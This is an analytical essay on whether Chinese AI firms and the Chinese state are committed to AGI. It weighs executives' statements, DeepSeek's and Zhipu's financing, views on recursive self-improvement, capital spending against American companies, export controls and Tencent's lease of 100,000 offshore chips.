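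Danger seems to play almost no part in Liang's thinking. ChinaTalk reports that the risks of AGI never came up in the four hours with investors. That proves little by itself, because the investors had come to ask about revenue and chips. But ChinaTalk had noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity, only unravelling the mystery of AGI "with curiosity". Liang's silence about risk doesn't mean he expects AI's abilities to be modest. When an investor asked whether training data would limit AI to what people already know, he said it could go beyond human knowledge and cited AlphaGo, the program that played a move no human had ever seen.

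Liang is therefore AGI-pilled by ChinaTalk's definition, and DeepSeek also meets Thompson's stricter one, which requires capital and computing power as well as belief. But on this evidence, Liang does not believe that building AGI first would bring a permanent victory, so he lacks that reason to race. An American company that slowed down would not be giving him what he considers a permanent victory.

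### What DeepSeek shows about the state

On 20 January 2025 Liang spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). This was a week before DeepSeek's success set off a fall in technology shares around the world, so officials had noticed the company before most foreigners did. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him sitting among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. In February he attended Xi's meeting with the heads of private companies.

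Both invitations show that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but they don't show why. The symposium was about general economic policy, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that hardware makers got the better seats at Xi's meeting. Li and Xi had good reason to honour a Chinese company that had embarrassed its American rivals despite the export controls, whatever they thought of its founder's views on AGI.

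China's local press has been open about those views. On 24 July 2026, as the transcript spread, a Hangzhou newspaper published *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人* ("Liang Wenfeng and Hassabis, two people who bet on AGI") (沈, 2026). The article compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, and praises the near-religious devotion of both men. An editor would probably not have printed it if the authorities had disapproved of the goal of building AGI. But its publication is no evidence that the authorities share that goal, since any city newspaper would praise a local founder who had become world-famous.

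DeepSeek's financing is better evidence. Before the first round closed in June 2026, reports had suggested that the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund would lead it. Liang led it himself with about 20 billion yuan, around 40% of the total. The fund put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and state investors provided 2% of the money.

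The skeptic can fairly call that a small stake, but the believer can reply that the fund got terms no other outside investor did. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership Liang manages, give up voting rights and hold their shares for five years, while the fund invested directly, with voting rights and no five-year holding requirement. No one has explained publicly why the fund reduced its investment. A loss of interest would favour the skeptic, but if Liang turned the money down to keep control, that would favour the believer, because it would mean the state wanted a larger stake than it got.

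The state's share grew sharply in October, when DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round. State investors provided about 27% of that, or roughly 28 billion yuan, compared with about 1 billion in June, according to 东方财富网, which relays figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the brokers CICC and CITIC Securities each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company registry records confirm the two telecom companies took part. The skeptic's argument based on the state's small stake was right in June but is much weaker now.

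The national AI fund, which exists to carry out the government's AI policy, invested the same 1 billion yuan as before. The new state money came from companies with their own commercial reasons to buy into DeepSeek before it goes public, and CITIC Securities is helping to prepare the listing. Beijing can tell state companies what to buy, so their motives may not be purely commercial, but there is no public evidence that it did so here. At DeepSeek's valuation, 28 billion yuan buys about 5% of the company. Liang still owned 67.4% after the fundraising, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

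Skeptics also cite Liang's remark that the government wouldn't give him a cent. He made it when an investor asked whether DeepSeek was modelled on Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. Liang answered that Bell Labs had not needed to make money and DeepSeek did. He can't have meant that the state wouldn't buy shares in DeepSeek, because the press was already reporting that it would. ChinaTalk advises against taking the remark literally, given how much power the Party has over any company, and interprets it as reassurance to investors that he would be careful with their money. He most likely meant that the government would not give DeepSeek grants or rescue it. That would count against a state AGI project, but the evidence is a single sentence from an unauthenticated transcript, and Liang was trying to raise money when he said it.

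ChinaTalk also thinks that Liang has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", and this part of the believer's reading holds up. He spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve how their products run AI models, which serves one of Beijing's firmest priorities. DeepSeek has received only modest help in return. If Beijing were backing DeepSeek to reach AGI first, it would have a strong reason to steer scarce Huawei chips towards the company, yet Huawei allocated more to the big internet companies. Liang's explanation that they needed the chips more may be true, but a government in a race would have wanted DeepSeek to have both Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. Beijing's visible gain from DeepSeek is progress towards self-sufficiency in chips, which it would keep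 even if Liang turned out to be wrong about AGI.

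## What other Chinese companies say about AGI

Liang has backed his talk of AGI by spending his own money and turning down easier business. The heads of several other Chinese companies have said much the same things about AGI, but most had cloud services or shares to sell at the time.

### Alibaba

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the keynote to developers and customers at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. According to the English text in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning, and that AI would go on to become artificial superintelligence (ASI) and improve itself. At the previous year's conference, he had said that the transformation to AGI was still in its early stages (Geopolitechs, 2024). ChinaTalk (2025) called the 2025 speech the first time a major Chinese technology company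 had seriously preached superintelligence.

Wu thinks AI has reached the stage of acting for people by using software and other tools. To surpass people, he said, it needs raw data from the physical world. For example, a carmaker planning a new model relies on customer surveys, but an AI that could read all the data from the vehicles might design a better car. AI must also learn to build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its models' design. After that "singularity", Wu expects technology to advance at unimaginable speed, and he mentioned interstellar travel.

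Wu gave no date for any of this. Much of the speech was about who would supply the computing power. He predicted that only five or six "super AI clouds" might serve the whole world, and Alibaba wants to run one of them. He made the same case at a conference in Wuzhen that November (zhangxinyue, 2025). A cloud company gains if its customers believe ASI is coming, whether or not it is. But Wu could have sold cloud computing by talking only about AI agents, so the fact that he talked about superintelligence is some evidence that he believes in it.

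In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, expressed more modest expectations. He said that progress in AI was linear and only felt explosive to the people watching it. He also said that what people call AGI is really about solving "long-tail" problems, the rare ones for which a user can find no help anywhere. A machine that could do this would be extremely useful but far short of Wu's superintelligence.

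### Zhipu

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier. In a letter to staff that day, its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, promised a new flagship model and more frontier research, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026).

Tang told the summit that AGI needs long-term investment and won't bring quick wins. He also warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, according to *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), ChinaTalk's partial translation of the proceedings. He said that Chinese companies publish their best models and American companies mostly don't, so comparisons among open models overstate China's position. Tang is a founder whose company's shares had just begun trading, so he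 had a strong reason not to say this, which makes it more believable than most of what he said that week.

In July Tang wrote to staff again, announcing a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists its four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and safety. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes self-training as AI systems creating new knowledge through self-play. DeepMind used self-play to master Go, where a program can improve by playing against itself because the rules always determine who won. Most research has no comparable rules for judging results, so self-training is still a goal, and Zhipu has shown no general method for achieving it.

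Zhipu has assigned money to it, though. The company said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion financing round on new GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to the business site Inc. Russia. That is up to $3 billion, but Zhipu would have had to pay for new models anyway, and the announcement doesn't show how much will go to self-training. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

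### Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, spent most of his AGI-Next talk explaining how his team gets models to learn more from each piece of text and handle longer inputs. He then quoted an exchange with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, on why people should keep developing AGI. He said that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. This is a strong claim about AGI's value, but it doesn't indicate when he expects AGI to arrive. The engineering he described is useful for both AGI and cheaper office agents.

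MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, says AGI must be able to handle images and sound as well as text. But Qian reports other Chinese companies widely see MiniMax as purely commercial. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. It did not present this as a step towards AGI, and a software company has obvious reasons to automate programming.

When Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, worked in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, he opened his talks with a slide describing autonomous learning as the most important aspect of ASI. At AGI-Next, he said autonomous learning had already begun, citing Anthropic's Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. But he expected "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap", held back by inefficiency and other limits.

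Yao sounded equally calm in front of Tencent's cloud customers in Beijing on 5 June 2026. He said that AI methods had become highly mature and that the harder task now was finding good problems to solve with them (Sinica Podcast, *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, 2026). He had joined Tencent largely because its many products supply such problems. *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reports that he also played down worries that Tencent was behind. He would probably have been less relaxed if he expected the first company to reach AGI to win everything, although the chief scientist of a company that is behind has good reason to say that there is plenty of time.

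### The doubters

Baidu's Robin Li made his "far from AGI" remark before April 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the remark is poor evidence of what he thinks now. 01.AI, the start-up founded by investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped trying to train the very largest models in early 2025 and turned to business applications. A small company might do that because it can't afford the chips, even if its view of AGI hasn't changed.

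Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is a better example for skeptics. Qian reports that Ren thinks China uses AI to solve practical problems of development, while America pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also thinks bringing AI to everyone is more important than chasing AGI. Both men are discussing what China should put first, and neither says that AGI is impossible or far off. Huawei sells equipment to companies that deploy AI, so Ren's opinion suits his business, just as Wu's suits Alibaba's.

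### A loop through robots or through code

People in Silicon Valley usually describe recursive self-improvement as a software process in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments. In her essay on self-improvement, Qian argues that Chinese researchers mostly picture a larger, slower loop that passes through the physical world.

She takes her model of the loop from Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive. In his model, engineers first build a "brain" that understands language and images and can predict how its surroundings will behave. They then give it hands and feet so it can learn by acting, as Song-Chun Zhu proposes. Qian finds versions of this idea among company founders and at state institutes. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects AI to interact first with people, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world.

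This loop would be slow because a robot can practise a task such as pouring tea only as fast as the task can physically be done. A laboratory with enough chips can run thousands of software experiments at once. Qian thinks Chinese researchers hold this view partly because it suits their circumstances. If AGI depended mainly on automated programming, China's shortage of chips would be the central obstacle, whereas a route through robots would make use of its factories. She suggests that the chip shortage, the government's priorities and sincere conviction have shaped one another.

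Her account describes the academics better than the companies. Even Wu, whom she cites as a proponent of the physical loop, wants models to redesign their own architectures, and he calls better coding a necessary step towards AGI. Raw data from a car's sensors would also help an AI without a body. Zhipu treats coding agents as central, and DeepSeek's roadmap puts robots last.

Qian knows much of this evidence and warns American readers not to be reassured by the physical loop. She cites the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that says its system found more than 100 new neural-network designs by itself in two days. Neither the institute nor MiniMax called its work recursive self-improvement. She concludes that outsiders who look for the American term will miss equivalent Chinese work.

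The term "recursive self-improvement" became common later in 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap as Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", which CNA covered in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

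The paper sets out five stages. At first, AI only carries out improvements that engineers have specified. It then starts to choose how to improve itself, and later decides what new data or experience it needs. In the fifth stage, it keeps improving its own methods of improvement. An improvement counts only if it outlasts the task and passes to later versions of the system, so a chatbot correcting one answer doesn't qualify. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers give no dates and see a fairly clear path for software but much greater obstacles for robotics.

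That is close to the American view. The paper is weak evidence of what ByteDance intends, since companies let their researchers publish many ideas they never fund. But together with Tang's statements and Zhipu's spending plan, it suggests that by late 2026 the leading Chinese developers were pursuing the software loop first and expected the physical one to follow.

### How much to discount for marketing

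Zhang Peng described his loop in an interview shortly before Zhipu went public. Tang's January letter appeared on the day of the listing, and his summit followed that weekend. Semafor reports that Zhipu also plans to spend the proceeds of a mainland Chinese listing on pursuing AGI. Even the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* describes Zhipu as a company prospectus might, as the world's first listed company centred on AGI foundation models.

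In China, people use the term "AGI" to sell courses as well as shares. Some members of the "Way to AGI" wiki that Qian studied use the wiki to recruit customers for courses that cost up to 5,000 yuan. The wiki also ranks 26 "AI leaders" and includes a quotation from each. Only two of the quotations are about AGI, and the one from Liang is about open source. Zhipu co-sponsored a contest with the community in 2025, but AGI did not appear on the contest website that Qian examined.

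In *Topology of "China AI"*, an interviewer suggests to an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies that Chinese founders talk about AGI because it brings them prestige and government subsidies. The engineer agrees, and says Liang is the only person in the industry he can think of who is truly committed to AGI. He has no obvious reason to flatter Liang, but this is one person's view from 2025, before Zhipu announced its plan.

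ChinaTalk's Skeptic argued in 2025 that Chinese investors were unmoved by founders' ambitions to build AGI. If so, founders had little to gain by telling investors about these ambitions, and skeptics have less reason to doubt what founders said about AGI at the time. Some founders may still have talked about AGI to win government subsidies, though officials were mostly asking for applications of AI. Statements from 2026 deserve more doubt, because investors were then paying billions for shares in companies that promised AGI.

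A statement deserves more weight when the speaker risks something by making it. Wu risked very little with what he said in Hangzhou, while Tang risked more when he said that China might be falling further behind. Tang also took a risk when he told staff that research would come before sales, because investors in a newly listed company generally want sales to come first. Zhipu's promise to spend 60% of its new money on a specific purpose is even stronger evidence, because shareholders can check whether the company keeps it.

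American companies' claims about AGI deserve the same skepticism. They also raise money on the promise of AGI and have found the Chinese threat useful in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret there that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. Anyone who takes Sam Altman at his word but treats Tang as a salesman will find a difference between the two countries that may come entirely from this double standard. But equal skepticism still leaves a difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic have spent far more on their stated goal than any Chinese company has, even if export controls explain part of the difference.

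### "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled"

In November 2026, jacquesthibs passed on the impression that Chinese companies are AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled. Alibaba's chief executive has devoted a speech to ASI, but whether that makes the company an exception depends on what counts as being ASI-pilled. *The three AI pills*, another LessWrong post, excludes anyone who imagines a machine that merely does every human job, even if they call it "ASI". The post adds that being ASI-pilled doesn't require believing that ASI will arrive by a particular date.

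Wu meets part of that standard, because he expects ASI to solve scientific problems that people can't, at a speed they can't imagine. But the world he describes afterwards is rather familiar. In it, households and factories have agents working around the clock, everyone relies on the equivalent of 100 chips, and a few cloud companies sell intelligence much as utilities sell electricity. He doesn't discuss how ASI would affect the balance of power between countries, or whether people could control it.

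In January, Tang had a narrower idea of superintelligence. He told AGI-Next that computers can store more than people, write more complex logic and search faster, and that a machine combining these strengths might exceed human ability "in certain areas". His warning in November about human oversight suggests that he has since taken the broader idea more seriously. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at China's top laboratories still saw an existential threat as distant. In the same article, Qian suggests this is because people at American laboratories work with more advanced systems and so may see more dangerous things.

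The description is roughly right if being ASI-pilled means expecting a machine that would overturn the world order or escape human control, but it is wrong if the term only means thinking that superintelligence is possible, because Wu and Yao plainly think so. The description may also soon be outdated if Qian is right that Chinese researchers will worry more as their own models improve.

### Can a follower catch up?

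Chinese developers can believe in AGI without hurrying if, like Yao, they expect to copy whoever builds it first. At AGI-Next he suggested that copying might take a few months. A follower saves money because the leader has already paid for the experiments that failed. DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering. In the summer of 2026 one of Zhipu's co-founders told Elon Musk on X that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports that an American think tank predicted China would do so by February 2027.

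Speakers at the summit also gave reasons to doubt that this will always work. A team that knows a method works still needs the chips to run it, and Lin estimated that the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American companies put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. When the moderator asked for the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the probability "quite high", but named OpenAI as the company most likely to discover the next major technique.

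Recursive self-improvement would be the hardest thing to copy. If a Chinese company always stays six months behind, the gap in ability stays about the same while progress is steady. But if the leader's AI is speeding up the leader's research, each six months brings more progress than the last, and the same delay leaves the follower further behind in ability. The follower might speed up in the same way after copying the method, but it would have fewer chips to run its automated researchers on. The argument from R1 doesn't cover this case, because R1 was a copy of a technique, not of a process that was still accelerating.

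Some companies may hold the fast-follower view partly because they can't get enough chips to lead. Yao isn't satisfied with it. He said that China has too few people willing to take very risky bets, and that its core remaining problem may be whether it can lead a new paradigm. Tang predicted that such a breakthrough would certainly come in 2026 and hoped that Zhipu would make it.

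## Money and computing power

Founders' promises to build AGI mean little unless someone pays for the chips. When ChinaTalk staged its debate in April 2025, Chinese companies were spending so much less than American ones that the gap alone was almost enough to support the Skeptic's position. By late 2026 the gap was still very large but had narrowed, and Tencent was spending about the same share of its revenue on equipment as Amazon.

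### The sums of early 2025

The Believer's biggest figure is the 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years that the state-owned Bank of China announced in January 2025. The main economic ministries sent officials to the launch, ChinaTalk reports, and the bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The Skeptic noted that this is about $28 billion a year for the whole AI industry, while Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing power.

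The Believer replied that the bank had named computing centres in eight designated hubs as a priority, so much of the money might pay for large data centres. But the bank was offering loans, bonds, leases and insurance as well as buying shares. A company has to repay a loan whether or not its research succeeds, so loans are a better way to finance a robot factory than a search for AGI.

Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. Skeptics reply that the pledge averages $17.5 billion a year, much less than Amazon ($77.8 billion), Microsoft ($75.6 billion) or Google ($52.6 billion) spent in 2024.

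The Believer also cited the $47 billion third round of the state's "Big Fund" for semiconductors. But the state launched the fund in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and has many uses for chips besides AGI.

Some private investors were becoming less skeptical of AGI. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had dismissed AGI's advocates as "delusional" in 2024. In February 2025, after DeepSeek's success had drawn worldwide attention, he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

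### Spending in late 2026

Companies report most of this spending as capital expenditure, which is money for buildings, chips and other equipment they will use for years. Tencent's capital expenditure has changed the most. Tencent (2025) reported 13 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, down 24% from a year earlier. In the same quarter of 2026 it spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

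In May 2026, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* (2026) ("ByteDance greatly increases its AI investment") reported market forecasts that Tencent would spend 90 to 100 billion yuan that year. Tencent had already spent 166 billion by the end of September.

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. At that rate, it would spend the 380 billion yuan it promised over three years in less than two. Wu has said that spending will exceed that amount, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom* ("China's AI boom"). Alibaba also plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, enough to power about 130 clusters of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. However, much of that capacity would run ordinary cloud services, and Alibaba could easily change the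 plan before 2032.

The table compares the two companies' spending, converted to dollars at the exchange rate of the time, with the combined spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. The American figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in market value because of AI").

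| Capital spending | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | $1.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Alibaba | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Four American companies together | $113 billion | $207 billion |

In 2025 the two Chinese companies together spent about one eighteenth as much as the four American ones. In 2026 they spent a little under a tenth as much, even though the American companies nearly doubled their spending.

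ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could change the comparison considerably, but it is privately held and the figures come from unnamed people. It first planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, according to Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026). By May it had raised the plan by at least a quarter, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). Sources in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars) said ByteDance was discussing up to US$70 billion for 2026 and about US$100 billion for 2027, compared with about US$25 billion in 2025. They also said the company reviews these figures at least every quarter and might end up spending a very different amount.

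The four American companies have raised their plans for 2026 too, from up to $725 billion in the spring to up to $745 billion in July. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the latest range as $720–740 billion and attributes the slight fall to late deliveries at Microsoft. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. If Tencent and Alibaba keep spending at their third-quarter rate to the end of the year, and ByteDance spends between $30 billion and $70 billion, the three Chinese companies will spend very roughly $100–140 billion in 2026. The four American companies would then spend five to eight times as much.

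Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the real gap is smaller because data centres cost less to build in China, and that the gap "in raw ambition is narrower still". He is probably right about the buildings, but they are only part of the cost. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reports that ByteDance raised its budget partly because memory chips had become more expensive. Some of the extra money therefore buys no extra computing power.

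State funding is small compared with company spending. RAND put the national AI fund at $8.2 billion in 2025. State-owned companies invested about half that amount in DeepSeek alone in October 2026. Even the Bank of China's trillion yuan is only 200 billion a year, about what ByteDance alone was planning to spend by May 2026. Most of the recent growth in Chinese AI spending is therefore evidence about the companies, and only weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

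### How much of it is for AI

None of these totals is purely for AI. Alibaba's three-year promise covered cloud computing in general, including the storage and ordinary servers that shops and banks rent. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud and computing business took in 60.97 billion yuan, including 17.92 billion (29%) from AI products, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. AI's share of new spending is probably higher than its share of revenue, because AI is growing fastest and needs the most expensive chips.

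ByteDance set aside about half of its first 2026 budget for advanced chips, but it uses some of those chips to recommend videos on TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Tencent had promised to spend at least 36 billion yuan on AI in 2026, which would have been over a third of the total analysts expected in May. It hasn't said how much of its much larger recent spending went to AI. The American totals also include spending on things other than AI, since Amazon's capital budget covers warehouses and delivery vans.

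AI spending is in turn much broader than spending on AGI. According to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), Tencent was buying computing power to improve its Hy models, run its office agent WorkBuddy, add AI to its other products and serve outside cloud customers. Only improving the models would clearly help anyone build AGI, and Tencent would need better models for WorkBuddy anyway.

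### Spending as a share of revenue

A company with a tenth of its rival's revenue can't match its rival's spending, however much it believes in AGI. Spending as a share of revenue is therefore a reasonable measure of each company's intent.

Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, or 39% of its revenue of 207.3 billion, up from 7% a year earlier. Amazon spent $75.8 billion in the same quarter, about six times as much as Tencent. That would be 39% of its revenue if it took in about $193 billion. Amazon's revenue was about $180 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its cloud business's quarterly revenue has since grown by about $13 billion. If the rest of Amazon grew at all, Tencent spent a slightly larger share of its revenue than Amazon did.

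The result depends on which companies you compare. Meta spent $35 billion, which would match Tencent's spending as a share of revenue if Meta's revenue were $89 billion. Meta's revenue a year earlier was only about $51 billion, so it almost certainly spent a larger share of its revenue than Tencent did. Alibaba spent 19% of its revenue, less than half Tencent's share.

ByteDance's share is an estimate. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* puts its net profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion, and 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) ("ByteDance's net profit falls in the first half of 2026 as it spends more on AI") gives a profit margin of about 16.7%. Together these figures imply revenue of about $120 billion in six months, or $240 billion a year. A budget of $30 billion would be about 12% of revenue, and one of $70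 billion about 29%.

Capital spending also leaves out computing power that a company rents. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. The company said the figure would have been plus 16.9 billion without its advance payments for computing power. Those payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, on top of its capital spending.

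At least for Tencent, spending supports the believer position more in relative terms than in absolute terms. But Tencent told investors that its capital spending is near its peak, will stay around that level through 2027 and will gradually fall from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* ("Tencent results call: limited AI computing power delays model development, capital spending expected to fall from 2028"). A company that expected AGI around 2028, and expected those with the most chips to benefit most, would have little reason to plan for lower spending.

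### What investors think now

In 2025 ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that no Chinese investor was making a large bet on AGI. The money DeepSeek and Zhipu have raised since then makes that claim hard to defend. ByteDance has borrowed about $30 billion from banks, reportedly its largest loan, and Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August 2026 to pay for data centres.

Alibaba's shares fell by about 40% between the start of 2026 and mid-November, partly because investors worried about its spending on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together lost almost $900 billion in market value after they reported their third-quarter spending. A skeptic could take Alibaba's fall as a sign that Chinese markets still don't believe in AGI, but investors in both China and the US are asking when the spending will earn a return.

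Alibaba's managers have mostly answered as managers of a cloud business would. Wu said in November 2025 that he saw no real danger of an AI bubble in the next three years, and that Alibaba might invest "aggressively" to keep up with demand, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. A year later, in Alibaba's published results (2026), its finance chief promised "disciplined investments" with an eye on returns. Neither needed AGI to justify the spending, because customers were already paying for the capacity.

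### Too few chips or too little belief

China had no clusters of 100,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's debate did not settle whether the cause was export controls or a lack of belief in AGI. As evidence for a lack of belief, the Skeptic cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, many of which sat underused in smaller data centres.

The Skeptic's count ignores differences between chips. RAND found that Huawei's chips lagged behind Nvidia's, and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware by mid-2025. To train a very large model, thousands of chips must work on the same job and constantly exchange results, so a mixture of chips in distant cities is a poor substitute for one large cluster. Even an investor with strong conviction might not have found 100,000 suitable chips for sale.

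RAND also lists the inefficient allocation of chips among the wasteful parts of Chinese industrial policy. Where officials put chips in the wrong places, the idle chips are evidence of how the officials planned, not of what DeepSeek or Moonshot believed. But they still support the Skeptic's doubts about the state's commitment, because the state could have collected the best chips for the best laboratories and didn't.

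Several kinds of evidence could help to separate a lack of chips from a lack of belief.

One test is what companies do with their good chips when they are free to choose. A company that puts AGI first should use most of them for research and for training new models, even if customers have to wait. Tencent said in late 2025 that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business because it was keeping chips for its own use. That use includes more than research, since Tencent was crediting AI in the same period with better advertising and more popular games. By the autumn of 2026 it was assigning more computing power to outside customers again. Lin Junyang also said that his team at Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers. This evidence favors the skeptics, though a company that is short of chips may need the customers' money to buy more.

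Smuggling is better evidence for the believers. RAND reports that Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, smuggled them and built data centres from Mexico to Malaysia to get around the controls. People don't take legal risks to get something they already have enough of, so smuggling is evidence against the idea that China had plenty of usable chips, though it doesn't show what the buyers wanted them for.

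Pay is a test of commitment that export controls affect much less, since no American rule stops a Chinese company from offering researchers more money. Qian reports that salaries at leading Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones, and that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Companies that thought the next few years would be decisive might pay more. But part of the pay gap may also come from export controls, because a researcher is worth less to a laboratory that can't give them enough chips. Qian says that compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to try new ideas.

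### Tencent's 100,000 rented chips

If American export controls were what kept Chinese companies from using 100,000 advanced chips, we would expect those companies to rent them where the controls didn't apply. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had done this.

*China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a report that Tencent agreed earlier that year to rent about 100,000 advanced chips for five years from Oracle, an American cloud company. The lease is worth an estimated $7 billion, with about 30% payable in advance. The information comes from unnamed people, Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither company responded to Reuters' questions. Tencent's large advance payments for computing power are consistent with the report but don't confirm it.

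That many chips would make a cluster of the size that nobody in China was building in 2025. But they are in several data centres in South-east Asia, so Tencent may not be able to use them all to train one model.

Over five years, or 43,800 hours, 100,000 chips provide 4.38 billion chip-hours, so Tencent's $7 billion works out to about $1.60 per chip-hour. According to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, that is 43% below the usual rate for an H100, though neither company has said which chips they are. Any customer who signs for five years and pays nearly a third in advance would expect a discount. The apparently low price shows that Tencent negotiated well, but it doesn't show whether Tencent would have paid well above the market rate, as a buyer desperate to reach AGI first might.

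The lease is good evidence against the claim that Chinese companies didn't want computing power on this scale. It is weaker evidence of a commitment to AGI, because Tencent also wants the chips for products such as image generators, and its chief AI scientist has been saying there is no hurry.

### After Washington closed the overseas route

An American rule restricting this kind of rental took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. A supplier now needs a licence to provide chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts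 at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If Tencent's rented chips are H100s or H200s, its lease is more than 130 times the limit.

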